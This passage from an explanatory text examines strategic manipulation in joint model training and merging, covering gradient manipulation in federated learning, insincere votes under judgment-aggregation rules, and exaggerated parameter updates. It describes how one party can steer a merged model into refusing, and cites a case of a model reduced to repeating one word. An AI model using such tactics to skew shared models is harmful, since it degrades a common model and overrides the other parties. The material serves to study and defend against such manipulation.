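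Chen and Wang also propose payments, but without a central organiser. After each step, two neighbours compare how abruptly their parameters changed course, and the one with the larger change pays the other. An honest party with unusual aims might also have to pay, though payments between honest parties shrink to zero as training continues. For convex losses, Chen and Wang prove that a party's total gain from lying stays finite however long training lasts. In experiments on recognising handwriting and predicting the next character in Shakespeare, two of five parties manipulated their gradients, which made the shared model less accurate. Payments reduced this harm.

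### Insincere votes on reasons

Besides lying about levels and rewards, which express how much it wants something, a party can misstate its reasons. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive to do so. A party has an opportunity if it can bring the group's judgment on some proposition into line with its own by submitting false judgments. They prove that a rule open to all rational judgment sets never gives such an opportunity if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that additional support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it.

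The earlier impossibility theorems also relied on independence, which leads to a similar result here. Suppose the parties in the textbook case also vote on the rule that connects the two reasons to the conclusion. Then dictatorships are the only non-manipulable aggregation methods that always give complete and consistent judgments and can accept or reject each proposition. If the connecting rule is fixed instead, requiring unanimity for every "yes" also meets these conditions.

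The premise-based procedure violates independence, which a party can exploit, as in the textbook case. If all three parties vote honestly, both reasons pass and the model answers, which party 3 opposes. If party 3 falsely votes "no" on benefit, that reason fails and the model refuses. Party 2 can get the same result by falsely voting "no" on lawfulness.

Whether party 3 should lie depends on what it cares about. The lie gets party 3 the decision it wants but commits the group to a view about benefit that party 3 rejects. Dietrich and List call members reason-oriented if they care only about the group's judgments on the reasons, and prove that the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for such members. It is not strategy-proof for outcome-oriented members, who care only about the conclusion. Their best strategy is to accept every reason if they want the conclusion and reject every reason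 if they don't. If parties 2 and 3 are outcome-oriented, both would vote "no" on both reasons, and the model would refuse, just as in a vote on the conclusion alone.

Dietrich and List prove that when outcome-oriented members vote strategically, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures always lead to the same decision. The premise-based procedure also leaves a false record of the members' views, because the group rejects two reasons that most of them accept.

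Some definitions of manipulation are less strict. In *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations*, Dokow and Falik (2018) distinguish lies that gain a party the group's agreement on at least one issue, lies that gain agreement on more issues than they lose, and lies that gain agreement on at least one issue and lose it on none. Party 3's lie is only of the first kind, because the group agrees with Party 3 on one proposition out of three whether or not it lies. If a rule must prevent only the third kind, it can treat all members equally, whatever the agenda.

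If merging combines reasons inside the network, the parties' motives matter in the same way. A party whose reward scores only replies is outcome-oriented. It doesn't care whether its copy represents lawfulness accurately, and it may gain by teaching the copy that every request of a certain kind is both unlawful and harmful. The premise-based reading is plausible only if the parties also reward correct judgments on the reasons and care about those judgments in the merged model. A party that votes only on conclusions has nothing to gain by lying, but merging averages parameters rather than counting votes on conclusions.

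### Reasons for restraint

A party needs to know the others' submissions to work out how much to exaggerate. In the first example, suppose the fourth party wants 24 instead of 4. The last party would now get its ideal mean of 8 by submitting honestly, while submitting 28 would push the mean to 12. The calculation is harder still if the organiser has not yet fixed the coefficients.

Keeping submissions secret protects the median even when parties have less orderly preferences, such as liking both extremes better than the middle. Such parties can gain by lying, but *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) shows that when the number of parties n is odd, a party needs to know at least (n + 1)/2 of the other submissions to manipulate safely. With five parties, that means three of the other four. Sun and colleagues' first lie, by contrast, benefits a party without any such knowledge,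 so secrecy does not remove every incentive to exaggerate.

Large exaggerations can also break the model. If five parties have equal coefficients and the other four leave the base model unchanged, the fifth must make its update five times as large for the merged model to match its sincere copy. Song and Zheng's bound on the damage from averaging grows with the squared distance between copies, so this exaggeration makes the bound 25 times as large. In an extreme case, Shi and colleagues reduced a model to repeating one word.

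The exaggerating party also has to use the merged model, so it will normally stop well before that point. But a damaged model hurts some parties more than others. Party 1 needs a model that can still write competent instructions, while party 2 mainly wants to keep the instructions from spreading and might accept a lot of damage to do so.
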